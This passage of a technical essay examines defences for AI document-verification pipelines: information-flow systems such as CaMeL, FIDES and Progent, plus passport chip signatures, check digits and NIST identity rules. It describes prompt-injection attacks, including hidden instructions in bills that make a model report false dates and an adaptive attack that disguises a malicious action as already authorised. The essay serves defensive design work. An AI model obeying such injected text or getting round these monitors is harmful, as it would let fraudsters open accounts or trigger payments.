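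The likely reason is that banking tasks often require the agent to act on what it reads. Microsoft researchers separately judged that in 43.8% of the banking tasks, compared with 5% of the office tasks, the agent had to look at data before it could choose its actions. Document verification always requires this, because the bank can't decide until someone or something has read the document.

Garby and colleagues also found gaps in CaMeL's record-keeping. The interpreter updates a variable's record only when the program changes the variable. Suppose a program starts with "approved = yes" and changes it to "no" if the bill is too old. If the quarantined model wrongly reports a recent date, the program skips the change, and the record doesn't show that the approval depended on the bill. An approval based on an untrusted date would then appear trusted. Garby and colleagues demonstrate the same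 problem with a leaked account balance.

Another gap arose because CaMeL retries failed programs in a loop outside its interpreter, where nothing tracks the data. This breaks the requirement that the monitor always be invoked. Garby and colleagues wrote their own system in the proof-checking language Lean and proved that secrets can't influence public outputs through such routes. The proof covers every program written in their language, including those a model generates, but it doesn't rule out secrets affecting whether a program finishes.

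### FIDES and its labels

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, Microsoft's version of the two-model idea. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) groups FIDES with CaMeL for that reason. FIDES gives each piece of data a confidentiality label and an integrity label, and new data inherits the labels of the data used to produce it.

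In a detailed version of the integrity label, the label lists everyone who could have written the data. If W(*x*) is the list for a value *x*, a value computed from *x* and *y* has the label

W(*x*) ∪ W(*y*).

For example, if the bank's software compares the name on a passport with the name on a web form, the result's label lists the applicant as the source, because the applicant supplied both. A match may be useful, but it isn't independent evidence.

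When a tool returns data less trusted than the conversation so far, FIDES puts that data in a variable and lets the main model read the rest. Before a consequential action, fixed code checks the trust labels. The strict policy requires the choice of action and all its details to be trusted. A looser policy might require a trusted recipient for a message but allow untrusted text in its body.

With these checks on, none of the attacks in AgentDojo achieved a result the policy was meant to prevent. By comparison, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent without checks. With its checks switched off, FIDES still allowed 21 successful attacks, so the variables alone did not stop every attack.

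On banking tasks, an ordinary agent completed 98.8% without the checks but only 37.5% with them, because once it read an untrusted file, the checks blocked most of its later actions. FIDES completed 52.5% with the checks. Across all four groups of tasks, FIDES beat the ordinary agent with the same checks by an average of about eight percentage points with GPT-4o and 16 with OpenAI's o1 reasoning model, which used the variables more skilfully.

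### Progent and its rules for each action

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) checks each tool call just before it runs, without changing the agent's design. Its rules allow or forbid a call according to the tool and its arguments. For example, a finance department could allow a payment only if the payee is on the supplier list and the amount doesn't exceed the purchase order. The software applies "forbid" rules first and blocks any call that no rule allows.

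Writing rules for every possible task would take too long, so a language model drafts them from the user's request. It may also propose changes after reading a tool's results, which creates a risk because those results can contain an injection. Progent therefore compares the old rules *P* with the proposed rules *P*′. If A(*P*) is the set of all tool calls that *P* allows, the change takes effect automatically only when

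A(*P*′) ⊆ A(*P*).

A solver, a program that decides logical questions, makes the comparison. Any change that would allow a new call needs approval. In the experiments, 6% of proposed changes needed approval.

Progent cut attack success from 39.9% to 1.0% on the AgentDojo benchmark and from 70.3% to 3.9% on another benchmark, ASB, while the agents completed about as many tasks as before. The researchers set the system to approve every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. The 1.0% is therefore evidence that the model drafted sensible rules, and it did not depend on the solver's guarantee. When people reviewed the rules and the expansions, attack success on AgentDojo fell to zero.

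*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that people make mistakes when writing rules by hand and that automatically generated rules depend on a model to filter out malicious instructions. The solver partly addresses this objection, because an injection can't widen the rules unnoticed. But the solver can't check whether the original rules were too permissive or whether a requested expansion is justified.

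Shi and colleagues exclude two kinds of attack from Progent's scope. Progent doesn't prevent attacks on the text that people read, such as those that make a summary misleading, and it can't stop an attack that uses only the actions the task requires.

### When the answer is itself the decision

Suppose the bank adopts typed messages. The quarantined model examines the electricity bill and returns

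{"genuine": true}

The privileged model, or a few lines of ordinary code, then opens the account. The message contains one boolean, which passes every type check but is also the trust decision. If an applicant's hidden instruction makes the quarantined model return "true", the system opens the account as designed, and the applicant does not need to hijack anything else.

Jacob and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their threat model excludes attacks that mislead a model with false input, and they list deception among the weaknesses of their design. Their shopping agent still has some protection because it takes the median score from all of a product's reviews, so one dishonest review among many makes little difference. The bank lacks this protection because it has only one bill, which the applicant supplied.

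Costa and colleagues consider letting an untrusted boolean through on purpose. Their argument is about capacity, since a choice between *n* options can carry at most

log₂ *n*

bits of an outsider's influence. A boolean carries one bit, which is too little for an instruction. FIDES can record the type of each value in its label, so a policy could accept an untrusted boolean where it would reject untrusted text. Their experiments didn't use this option, so the results say nothing about how safe it is. For their example, in which an agent checks whether an email contains a meeting request, it seems reasonable. A wrong answer there might add an unwanted meeting to a calendar.

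Counting bits doesn't work for verification, because the harm depends on what the answer allows. The answers to "does this email mention a meeting?" and "is this passport genuine?" each carry one bit. Elastic's alert system has the same weakness, because a high-confidence verdict of "false positive" closes the alert even though it is only a choice from a short list.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues offer a different reassurance in their example of an agent that collects invoices. A separate model examines each file and reports whether it is an invoice. A malicious file can trick that model into answering yes, but they point out that the attacker could have got the same answer by supplying a real invoice. This is a good argument when the attacker could get the same result honestly. It doesn't apply to the bank, because an applicant would have reason to cheat only if they lacked a genuine, recent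 bill.

### Safe actions and true values

The designs protect the choice of actions, while verification also depends on the truth of the values. Let *q* be the bank's instructions, *x* the document, and *v* = *M*(*x*) the typed value that the quarantined model extracts. The rest of the system then takes an action

*a* = π(*q*, *v*),

where π stands for the bank's fixed procedure. The document can affect the action only through *v*. If two documents produce the same value, the bank does the same thing with both, whatever else they contain. This is a real guarantee, and an ordinary agent has nothing like it.

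But the formula doesn't require *v* to be true. The applicant chooses *x*, and can choose one that produces the *v* needed to open the account. A forged bill, a misread digit and an instruction in the document that the model obeys can all produce the same false value, and π doesn't distinguish between them.

The few attacks that succeed against the strongest systems change the data that the user told the agent to act on. Garby and colleagues' agent resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks on banking tasks. In both failures, the user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. CaMeL's developers encountered the same case and excluded it from their threat model. No tracking system can identify it as an attack, because the agent did what the user asked with the data the user pointed to.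 Blocking every payment based on a file would prevent the attack, but it would also block legitimate payments.

Two-thirds of the attack combinations in the banking tests were much easier to stop because they needed a tool that the user's task never called for. An agent that fixed its plan in advance would generally resist them. A high overall score on this benchmark therefore gives limited information about tasks where the attacker wants the planned action to happen.

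If the bank applies the integrity rule strictly, the value "genuine: true" may not authorise an account, because it came from the applicant's file. The monitor has to require a value that the applicant couldn't have written, such as confirmation from the electricity company or a valid signature from a passport's chip. The model can still read the bill and fill in the record, and its reading can help staff find the right customer at the electricity company.

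A model's warnings can be more useful than its approval. Progent lets a model narrow an agent's permissions freely but requires approval before widening them, and a bank could treat verdicts in the same way. If the model reports that a bill looks altered, the bank's software can send the case to an employee immediately. If the model reports that the bill looks genuine, the software continues to the next check. An attacker who controls the model's answer then can't get the bill accepted just by making the model answer "genuine". Elastic could similarly let the model escalate alerts but not close them. That would remove much of the labour saving, which is why companies are tempted to let the model close alerts too.

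A bank may still endorse the model's verdict when little depends on it. For example, it could open an account that can receive money but can't send any until an independent check succeeds. The limit on the account then caps the loss, whatever the model's error rate.

### An attacker who knows about the monitor

Researchers tested most of these systems on fixed sets of attacks. Earlier defences had also looked strong in such tests until Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to those defences. In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues tested whether Progent would fail in the same way.

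They used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, both as the agent and to write Progent's rules. They tested the first eight user tasks in each of three AgentDojo groups and ran the whole study three times. Their adaptive attack described the malicious action as a harmless, already authorised step so that the model updating the rules would allow it. The table shows average attack success.

| Tasks | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
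|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack messaging | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office work | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent resisted the adaptive attack, which did only slightly better than the standard one on banking tasks and worse on messaging tasks. It probably did worse on messaging because the gentler wording meant to influence the rule-writing model also made the agent less likely to follow the attack's instructions. The low average success rate may therefore be due as much to a weak attack as to a strong defence.

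Progent's developers had found attack success of roughly 0.5 to 4.2% in their own adaptive tests, so the two studies agree, but they leave a lot untested. Narisetty and colleagues used one small model and one hand-written attack template, without the automated search that helped to defeat the earlier defences. The office tasks added nothing to the comparison, because the model ignored those injections even without a defence. The researchers also work for a company that builds security tools on the same principle, although they present the result cautiously.

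With this model, the defence reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1% and required about 15 times as many model calls per task. Shi and colleagues saw no comparable drop in task completion with GPT-4o, so a stronger model may avoid much of it.

Narisetty and colleagues did not test an attack that stays within the permitted actions, which is the most important omission for a bank. They plan to study this next. The attack they tested would not help an applicant with an old electricity bill, because the applicant wants the bank to take an action its rules already allow.

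### Wrong labels

A monitor that relies on provenance, the record of where data came from, can be no more reliable than the labels it starts with. Narisetty and colleagues found that none of the systems they surveyed adequately specified how these labels are assigned.

In their experiment, Costa and colleagues labelled a field as untrusted if at least one attack in AgentDojo targeted it. This gave them a clear baseline but hid the difficulty of labelling fields in practice. A bank has no list of future attacks and must decide for itself which fields an outsider can write to.

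Some of those decisions are unintuitive. Each entry in a web server's log contains a timestamp chosen by the server and request text chosen by a visitor, but a developer might label the whole log as trusted because the server wrote it. Labels can also be lost in storage. If the bank saves an applicant's address in its customer database, the address may look like the bank's own data to a program that reads it later. An employee who pastes part of an applicant's email into a request to the agent creates the same error, because these systems normally treat the user's words as trusted.

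Missing labels are dangerous if the software treats unlabelled data as trusted. Narisetty and colleagues report that the deployed form of FIDES does this, and Garby and colleagues' language does too. Garby and colleagues prove that labels spread correctly through a program, but this doesn't help if a developer forgot to add a label. The bank could make "untrusted" the default. Some legitimate tasks would then fail until somebody added a label, but staff would notice those failures, whereas a wrongly trusted field may go unnoticed until someone exploits it.

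Software that tracks labels can also lose them. Garby and colleagues found that when an untrusted value was inserted into a longer piece of text, CaMeL labeled the result as trusted. Progent avoids such errors by not tracking provenance, but then its rules can't distinguish an address the employee typed from the same address copied out of a bill. Adding provenance to a system like Progent is hard because it has access only to each tool's inputs and outputs, and a model may have rewritten the data in between. FIDES takes the cautious approach of giving a model's output the label of everything in its prompt. Under that rule, an extraction model's record always has the applicant's label.

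### Using a model to build the parser

A bank can also use a language model to help write or test a parser, but leave the model out of production. People and other software check the parser, and only the finished version reads files from outsiders. The parser can't follow natural-language instructions hidden in those files.

EverParse is the best-developed tool for the last step. It takes a precise description of a data format and generates a parser and a proof that the parser matches the description. According to slides from a meeting of the IETF, which develops internet standards, the parser accepts every valid packet, rejects every ill-formed one, and can't write outside its own memory. For some formats, EverParse also guarantees that each value has only one valid encoding, so two different files can't represent the same record.

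Microsoft uses EverParse in Hyper-V, its software for running virtual machines, where another program may change the input while the parser is reading it. The parser EverParse generates reads each byte at most once, so it can't check one version and then act on another. A system that stores a model's first reading of a bill and never rereads the file takes the same precaution.

Someone still has to write the format description and fit the new parser into old software. *From Legacy to Verified Parsers with AI* (LangSec Workshop, 2025) describes a method in which AI does much of this work.

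1. A tool called AutoParse uses AI to reorganise the old program so that the code that parses input is separate from the code that acts on it. This removes the scattered checks that LangSec researchers call shotgun parsing.
2. Another tool, 3DGen, uses AI to write a format description from the separated code and its documentation. It tests the description with symbolic testing, which works out inputs that would exercise particular parts of a program.
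3. EverParse turns the description into a verified parser.
4. The verified parser replaces the old one.

The proof covers only the step from description to parser. If the model misunderstood the format, EverParse will produce a parser that correctly implements the wrong format. A description that matches the old code may also preserve its mistakes. But engineers can review the description before anyone relies on it, and reviewing one description is much easier than reviewing a model's reading of every file. Applicants also have no part in producing the description, provided the engineers don't give the model files from outsiders. *Exploring Zero-Shot Prompting for Generating Data Format Descriptions* (Anantharaman and Varadharaju, 2025) studies the same task for tools that generate parsers in several programming languages.

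Models can also look for errors in existing, human-written parsers. A network parser has to drop malformed packets and decode the fields of valid ones, and a bug in either task can let an attacker corrupt memory or crash the device. *Large Language Models for Validating Network Protocol Parsers* (Zheng, Xie and Zhang, LangSec workshop, 2025) presents a way to compare a parser with the official standard for its protocol. The comparison is difficult because standards are long documents written for people.

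A model may also misread the standard. *Validating Network Protocol Parsers with Traceable RFC Document Interpretation* (2025) splits the standard into sections and records which section each rule came from. When the parser and the model's version of the format differ, the system checks the relevant section to see whether the parser has a bug or the model invented a rule. A model's mistake at this stage wastes some of an engineer's time, whereas a mistake in production could let a bad packet through.

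This approach suits anything with a stable format, including many security logs and the records that programs exchange. It can't produce a grammar for all electricity bills, but a model could help programmers write a template for each large supplier and update it when the layout changes. Bills that match a template would go to the fixed parser, and only the rest would go to an employee or to an extraction model whose output can't open an account.

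Reading documents with a fixed parser prevents injected instructions and random variation from affecting that step. It does not detect forgery, because the parser extracts an edited date the same way it extracts a genuine one.

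## Checking identity documents, contracts and logs without relying on the model's word

To detect an edited date, the bank needs to check it against a record the applicant couldn't have changed. Some passports have a chip containing data that the issuing government has signed. A finance department can compare an invoice with its own purchase order, and a security team can compare a log entry with records from another machine. An electricity bill rarely includes such a record, so the bank has to confirm the date with someone other than the applicant.

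### The part of a passport that has a grammar

The photo page of a passport ends with two lines of 44 characters called the machine-readable zone (MRZ). The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets the format in *Machine Readable Travel Documents*, which allows only capital letters, digits and the filler character "<", all in one typeface. Every field has a fixed position, and every date has the form year, month, day, so 4 May 2026 is always 260504. A short program can therefore recognise a valid MRZ, but not a valid electricity bill, because bills have no standard format.

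Several fields also have a check digit, which code can use to detect misreadings. The calculation below uses L898902C3, the number of the specimen passport in ICAO's *Specifications for Machine Readable Passports (MRPs) and other TD3 Size MRTDs*.

1. Replace each letter with a number, from A = 10 to Z = 35. L becomes 21 and C becomes 12.
2. Multiply the values by the weights 7, 3 and 1, repeated along the field.
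3. Add the products.
4. Divide the sum by 10. The remainder is the check digit.

| Character | L | 8 | 9 | 8 | 9 | 0 | 2 | C | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 21 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 9 | 0 | 2 | 12 | 3 |
| Weight | 7 | 3 | 1 | 7 | 3 | 1 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Product | 147 | 24 | 9 | 56 | 27 | 0 | 14 | 36 | 3 |

The products add up to 316, so the check digit is 6, which is the digit printed after the number on the specimen.

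If software misreads a character at a position with weight *w*, and the wrong value differs from the right one by *d*, the sum changes by *wd*. The check misses the error only if *wd* is a multiple of 10. Because 7, 3 and 1 share no factor with 10, *d* must be a multiple of 10. Two different digits differ by at most 9, so the check catches every misreading of one digit as another. It can miss a digit misread as a letter, or a letter as a digit. For example, S has the value 28, so reading the first 8 as S raises the sum to 376 and leaves the check digit at 6. The check also misses a swap of two neighbouring digits that differ by 5, and a random number passes one time in ten.

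This is still much better than a format check, which accepts any wrong digit. The bank's code has to do the sum itself, because asking the model whether the check digit is right would make the result depend on the model again.

The name is on the upper line and has no check digit. The five check digits cover the passport number, the date of birth, the expiry date, an optional personal number, and most of the lower line as a whole. Lee and colleagues' results also suggest that models may replace the spelling of a name with a more common one, so the bank needs another way to check names.

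Check digits don't stop a forger, because the rule for computing them is public and uses no secret. Anyone who changes the passport number can work out the new check digit in a minute.

The bank can also compare the MRZ with the text printed above it, but it can't require an exact match. D'ARTAGNAN becomes DARTAGNAN in the MRZ, CAÑON may become CANXXON, and a very long name is cut short. ICAO reports that some genuine passports have the wrong date of birth in the MRZ. Code can apply the published spelling rules, and a model can suggest why two names still differ, but an employee should decide whether the explanation is good enough.

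### What a signed chip adds

Many passports contain a chip that stores the MRZ data and the holder's photograph. The issuing country signs this data with a private key, so a forger can't produce a valid signature for altered data just by knowing the rule. Checking the signature is called passive authentication. The Secure Identity Alliance's *Making Secure Electronic Documents Cyber Resilient* and Regula's *Security Mechanisms for Electronic Documents* describe the steps:

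1. The bank gets the issuing country's root certificate from a trusted source, such as the directory ICAO runs, and not from the passport.
2. It uses this certificate to check the certificate of the office that signed the passport's data.
3. It uses the second certificate to check the signature on a list of hashes stored in the chip.
4. It computes the hash of each file on the chip and compares it with the list.

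If a forger changes the date of birth, the document fails at step 4. If they also change the list, it fails at step 3, and if they sign the new list with a home-made certificate, it fails at step 2.

Software that reads the chip but skips these steps gets well-formatted data with no evidence of where it came from. Keesing Technologies, which sells document-checking tools, warns buyers that reading a chip's contents is different from authenticating them.

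A criminal could copy all the signed data to another chip, and the signature would still be valid. Microblink's *Chip Authentication* describes a separate test that detects such copies. The original chip holds a private key that never leaves the chip, so only the original can respond correctly to a fresh challenge. Not every passport supports this kind of test.

The chip also helps catch misreadings of the printed page. To read the chip, a phone usually derives a key from the passport number, date of birth and expiry date in the MRZ. If software has read an 8 as an S, the key is wrong and the phone can't read the chip, even though the check digit passed. A language model could safely read the MRZ for this purpose, because after a mistake the applicant would only have to try again.

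A valid signature shows that a government issued the data, but not that the applicant is the person it describes. Someone may present a stolen passport, or one they obtained with a false application. The Secure Identity Alliance's *Understanding Public Key Infrastructure (PKI) in Passport Management* treats false applications as a separate kind of fraud. The bank can detect most stolen passports by comparing the applicant's face with the signed photograph, but it can do little about a false application that the passport office accepted.

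A mobile driving licence, which is stored on a phone, uses a similar signature. The issuer signs a list of hashes, one for each item, such as the name, date of birth or address. The holder can choose to share only some items, and the bank checks those against the signed list. The phone also proves that it holds a private key linked to the licence, so data copied to another phone won't pass the check. Some plastic licences have chips, and ISO (2017) specifies comparable signature checks for them.

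With either document, the bank gets signed fields and needs no model to extract them. It still needs a careful parser, since Kaminsky and colleagues found that programs can read different names from the same validly signed certificate. The code that checks the signature should pass its parsed values to the rest of the pipeline, so that no other program parses the data.

### What official guidance requires

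The most detailed public rules are in the *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST wrote them mainly for government services, so banks do not have to follow them, but they show what a standards body considers adequate.

The guidelines divide identity evidence into fair, strong and superior. Superior evidence contains data with the issuer's digital signature, and the organisation has to verify that signature back to a trusted root. For the middle of three assurance levels, an applicant needs one superior document, two strong ones, or one strong and one fair. Even fair evidence must have security features that make it hard to reproduce, so an ordinary PDF electricity bill, which has none, would not qualify.

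Even if a document looks genuine, the organisation must also check the applicant's name, government identifier and other core details with an authoritative source, such as the office that issued the document, or with a credible source whose data is traceable to an authoritative one. At the middle level, it may instead rely on the issuer's signature if the details come from superior evidence.

NIST allows automated inspection of document images, but with conditions:

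- The software may accept at most 10% of forged documents and reject at most 10% of genuine ones.
- It must compare the MRZ or barcode, if there is one, with the printed data.
- The applicant must photograph the document live, and the software must check that a physical document is present.
- The organisation must look for signs that someone has replaced the camera's output with a prepared image or video.
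- It must publish its test results.

The bank's original pipeline would fail the third condition because it accepts an uploaded photograph of a passport. The first condition allows software to accept up to ten of every 100 forged cards, so the separate check with an outside source is still important.

### How well software recognises forged cards

Image inspection would be more useful if detectors worked on cards they weren't trained on. Das, Kumar C and Ramachandra (2026) tested this in *From Forgeries to Foundation Models*, a July survey of forged identity documents. They used AI to put new text and faces into card layouts, printed 140 forgeries on plastic and photographed each with four devices. They combined the resulting 560 images with 136 images of genuine documents.

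They then tested nine publicly available models, six of which are shown in the table. DINOv2 is a general image model that the researchers adapted using other identity-card data, and EdgeDoc is designed to detect edited documents. Every detector has a threshold, and a stricter setting accepts fewer forgeries but rejects more genuine cards.

| Model | Forgeries accepted, default setting | Genuine cards rejected, default setting | Genuine cards rejected if 10% of forgeries pass | Genuine cards rejected if 1% of forgeries pass |
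|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 37.1% | 5.9% | 26.5% | 78.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 37.1% | 0% | 51.5% | 93.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.3% | 17.7% | 42.2% | 73.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30.7% | 2.9% | 96.7% | 100% |
| DINOv2 | 27.1% | 38.2% | 73.5% | 97.1% |
| EdgeDoc | 30.7% | 76.5% | 97.1% | 97.8% |

GPT-5 Mini rejected no genuine cards but accepted more than a third of the forgeries, so a bank that tested it only on genuine customers would not have discovered this weakness. At the strictest setting, all nine models rejected more than 70% of genuine cards. None of them could have met both of NIST's 10% limits on this collection. GPT-5 came closest, but it rejected 26.5% of genuine cards when it accepted 10% of forgeries.

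The test is small, and images of the same card are not independent. The multimodal models also had to generate their own confidence scores, which may be a poor basis for a threshold. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 are well behind the best models of late 2026, so these figures shouldn't be taken as current systems' error rates. A bank that wants to use a newer model would have to repeat the test with recent forgeries and the types of documents its customers use.

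Training a model on the kinds of documents it will check helps a great deal. Das and colleagues describe a small multimodal model trained on genuine Chilean and Mexican cards. Its equal error rate was 0.93% on Chilean cards and 5.99% on Mexican ones, but it was unstable on synthetic passports from Poland, Portugal and Spain. The equal error rate is the error rate at the setting where both kinds of error are equally common. In another study, researchers adapted a detector to a new country with cards from only 50 people and reached an average of 3.10%, though they tested only printed copies and cards shown on screens.

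Small digital edits are hard to detect. In a 2025 competition with 26 teams, no entry could reliably locate changes to small text fields when the forger had blended the edges. A forger who only needs a new expiry date would make this kind of edit. Das and colleagues report that the operator of one website sold more than 10,000 complete forgeries, generated with AI, for about $15 each.

Image models can also find fraud that isn't visible in any single application. One team grouped 20,448 Canadian identity cards by visual similarity and found 276 cases of fraud. Existing detectors had missed 222 of them. A bank could use a model this way to pick cases for investigation.

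### Contracts: a signature covers bytes

Contracts can also carry digital signatures. Signing software signs a hash of the file's bytes, so a valid signature shows only which key signed those bytes and that nobody has changed them since.

The page of the split-view contract shows a 60-day payment term, but its extracted text contains a 10-day one. Both terms are in the file, so the signature covers both and remains valid whichever one a program reads. The finance department therefore can't use the signature to determine which term the parties agreed to.

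The best independent evidence is the company's own record of the negotiation. If the company creates the final file and sends it out for signature, it can check that the returned signature matches the hash of the file it sent. The other party then has no control over the file's exact bytes, and the company can take the payment term from its own contract database instead of having a model extract it.

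This doesn't work when the other party insists on using its own file. The company can then turn the pages into images, run OCR on them, and compare the result with the last draft its lawyers approved. A model can group the differences and explain which ones might matter. A lawyer should see every difference in the clauses on payment, liability and termination, including those the model labels harmless.

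Developers can also require the model to support each extracted term with an exact quotation and a page number. Ordinary code can then check that the quotation appears on that page, which catches invented text. This check doesn't detect whether a later amendment overrides the clause, so a reviewer is still needed.

### Invoices with a page and a data file

Some electronic invoices contain two versions on purpose. The format known as ZUGFeRD in Germany and Factur-X in France puts a file of structured data inside a PDF. A person reads the page, while accounting software reads the structured data without needing OCR or a language model.

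The two versions are supposed to match, but the PDF format doesn't enforce this. If an invoice showed €1,000 on the page and €10,000 in the data, an employee would approve the first amount and the software would pay the second. This is a parser differential in which one of the readers is a person. A signature on the whole file would cover both amounts.

Germany's finance ministry has told businesses that if an invoice's page and its structured data differ, the structured data take precedence. This rule determines which version counts for tax, but it doesn't protect an employee who has seen only the page. The finance department's software should produce its own page from the structured data and show that to the employee. It can then compare the supplier's page with the data and hold the invoice if an amount or account number differs. A purely structured invoice avoids the problem because it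 has no supplier-made page.

Even if both versions agree, the invoice may be false. Fixed code can check three things against records that the supplier didn't write:

- The items and prices match the purchase order.
- The warehouse has recorded the delivery.
- The bank account is the one already on the supplier list.

If the account is new, an employee should call the supplier on a number from the company's own records, because a fraudster would put a false telephone number on the invoice too. International bank account numbers contain check digits, but anyone can compute them, as with passports.

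The model can read an irregular invoice, suggest which purchase order it belongs to, and explain a discrepancy. If it suggests the wrong order, the prices or items usually won't match. The model shouldn't be able to add a bank account to the supplier list or record a delivery, since the other checks depend on those records.

### Logs: keep the original fields

An intruder may have written part of the log that a security team uses to investigate the intrusion. Detection rules should run on the original fields before any model rewrites them. If a rule searches for the hash of a known malicious program, one wrong character would prevent a match, and Shapton and colleagues found that models handle hashes badly. A summary such as "the user ran a maintenance tool" may contain none of the text a rule searches for.

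Rules that check original fields can still fail when the rule and the server interpret the same input differently, which is called a parser differential. For example, if a web server decodes a request before acting on it, a rule that searches only the undecoded text may miss the attack. If the server can record the values it used, the team should store them with the original entry.

Keeping originals also lets the team search old logs when it learns about a new kind of attack. A summary contains only what seemed important when it was written, so it may leave out the entries the team now needs. Because storage costs money, the team may eventually have to delete the originals, but it should decide how long to keep them without asking the model which entries matter.

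An intruder who controls a machine may try to alter its log. The machine should therefore send entries promptly to a separate store where it can add records but not change them. The store can link entries with hashes. If *e*ᵢ is an entry and H is a hash function, the store computes

*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *e*ᵢ).

Changing an old log entry changes its hash and the hash of every later entry. If the team keeps a copy of the latest hash outside the log store, it can detect the change. This protects entries already in the store, but the intruder can still send new, false ones.

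To check a log entry, the team needs a record from another system. A firewall may have recorded the same connection, and a login service may show who was signed in. If an entry states that an administrator approved the activity, code can look for the approval in the company's change-management system. The entry alone doesn't prove the approval, since false claims of authority were among the attacks that worked in Pandey and Bhujang's tests.

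Summaries in those tests often hid the attack, so neither a summary nor a verdict based on the same text should be enough to close an alert. Elastic's fixed queries are safer because they can rely on facts the intruder's text doesn't control. The model can add context, suggest searches and move an alert up the queue.

Instead of reviewing every alert that the model considers harmless, analysts could check a random sample, but this leaves a lot of uncertainty. If they checked 300 of the roughly 17,400 alerts that Databricks did not escalate and found no missed attacks, the true share could still be as high as about 1%, because

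0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%.

One percent of 17,400 is 174 missed attacks. A sample also covers only past alerts, and an intruder who finds wording that fools the model can raise the rate overnight. Sampling is a reasonable compromise for alerts about activity that could do little harm, but not for those involving an administrator's account.

### The account-opening pipeline, redesigned

The bank can now give each field a source that the applicant doesn't control. The table follows the original five stages.

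| Stage and field | Independent source | Fixed check | Model's role | If there is a disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receive: uploaded bill | None | Size, type and hash; look for earlier copies | None | Ask for another file or return the stored record |
| Extract: passport number, birth date, expiry date | Issuer's signature on the chip | MRZ check digits, signature chain, hashes, test for a copied chip | May read the MRZ to open the chip | Retry, then send to an employee |
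| Normalise: name | Name in the signed data | Published spelling rules, then comparison with the web form | Suggests why names differ | Employee asks for evidence, such as a marriage certificate |
| Validate: applicant's face | Photograph in the signed data | Face-matching software with a fixed threshold, plus a live-capture check | None | Employee compares the faces |
| Validate: address | Electricity company or another reliable record | Compare name and address; mail a code to the address | Finds the supplier and customer number on the bill | Keep the account restricted and ask for other evidence |
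| Validate: date of bill | Electricity company | Confirm that the customer's account is current | Flags an old or altered bill | Use the company's answer; employee reviews the flag |
| Decide: open the account | Stored results of the checks above | Every required result is present and positive | None | Refuse, restrict or send to an employee |

The model's main remaining task is to read the bill, but the bank now uses its output only to look up the customer with the electricity company. If the model misreads the customer number, the company will normally find no such customer or return a name that doesn't match the passport. The bank must take the company's contact details from its own list, because otherwise an applicant could invent an electricity company and answer the bank's query themselves.

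In the earlier example, an applicant submits a five-month-old bill with a hidden instruction to record a recent date. The model may obey and write last week's date, but the system doesn't open accounts based on that date. The electricity company reports whether the applicant is still a customer, and its answer doesn't depend on anything in the PDF.

The mailed code tests whether the applicant can currently receive mail at the address, which the bill can't show. It doesn't prove that the applicant lives there. NIST also requires organisations to notify a successful applicant at a checked address and explain how to object, which gives a victim of identity theft a chance to find out that someone has used their identity.

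A short reference monitor makes the final decision from the stored results and can't call the model. The developers should prevent the extraction software from writing to the fields where the other checks store their results. If it could write "address confirmed" there, the bank would again be relying on the model's output.

### Applicants who have no chip

This pipeline is easy for a customer with a recent passport and a phone that can read it, but others will have an older document, an incompatible phone or a damaged chip. The bank could inspect images of their documents instead, but it would have to accept the error rates of image inspection. For example, if 1,500 of 10,000 honest applicants a month had no usable chip, software at NIST's limit could wrongly reject 150 of them. Based on GPT-5's results at the same level of accepted forgeries, it would wrongly reject about 400.

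A forger whose fake passport has no valid chip can also take the alternative route by telling the bank that the chip is broken. NIST lets an organisation treat a passport with an unreadable chip as strong evidence if it passes another inspection, but at the middle assurance level the applicant then needs a second document. The guidelines also require all routes to give comparable assurance overall. If a bank waives the chip check after three failed attempts and asks for nothing in its place, the check is effectively optional.

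People will have to handle many of these cases. NIST calls the trained staff who do this "trusted referees" and expects them to help applicants such as older people, people with disabilities and homeless people. Referees must record why the normal process failed, what evidence they saw and what they decided. Using referees costs more than using a model, and they can make mistakes or be bribed, so the guidelines also require controls against collusion.

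If the bank tells an applicant that the birth date matched but the address didn't, a criminal with stolen data can correct one field at a time. NIST requires organisations to prevent this, so honest applicants get less helpful explanations, and more of them will need to speak to an employee.

### When no independent source exists

Some facts can't be checked against a second record. A person who rents a room may never have had an electricity account, and someone who moved last week may not appear at the new address in any database. The electricity company may also refuse to answer banks, or privacy law may limit what it can disclose.

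A second record isn't always independent. If another lender once accepted a forged bill and reported the address to a credit bureau, the bureau's record would seem to confirm the same forgery. The bank should ask how each source learned a fact, and count two databases that copied it from one application as one source.

If no reliable record exists, NIST allows a trusted referee to compare additional documents with the strongest one available. It also allows someone whose identity the organisation has checked to vouch for the applicant. Both methods are weaker than confirmation from the issuer but better than asking a second model to read the same document.

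The bank can also keep the account restricted until the applicant has returned the mailed code and used the account normally for some months. A finance department can hold back part of a payment until someone confirms the delivery. A security team may cut a suspicious machine off from the network while an analyst investigates. This interrupts somebody's work if the alert was false, so the team needs to decide in advance which machines it is willing to disconnect.
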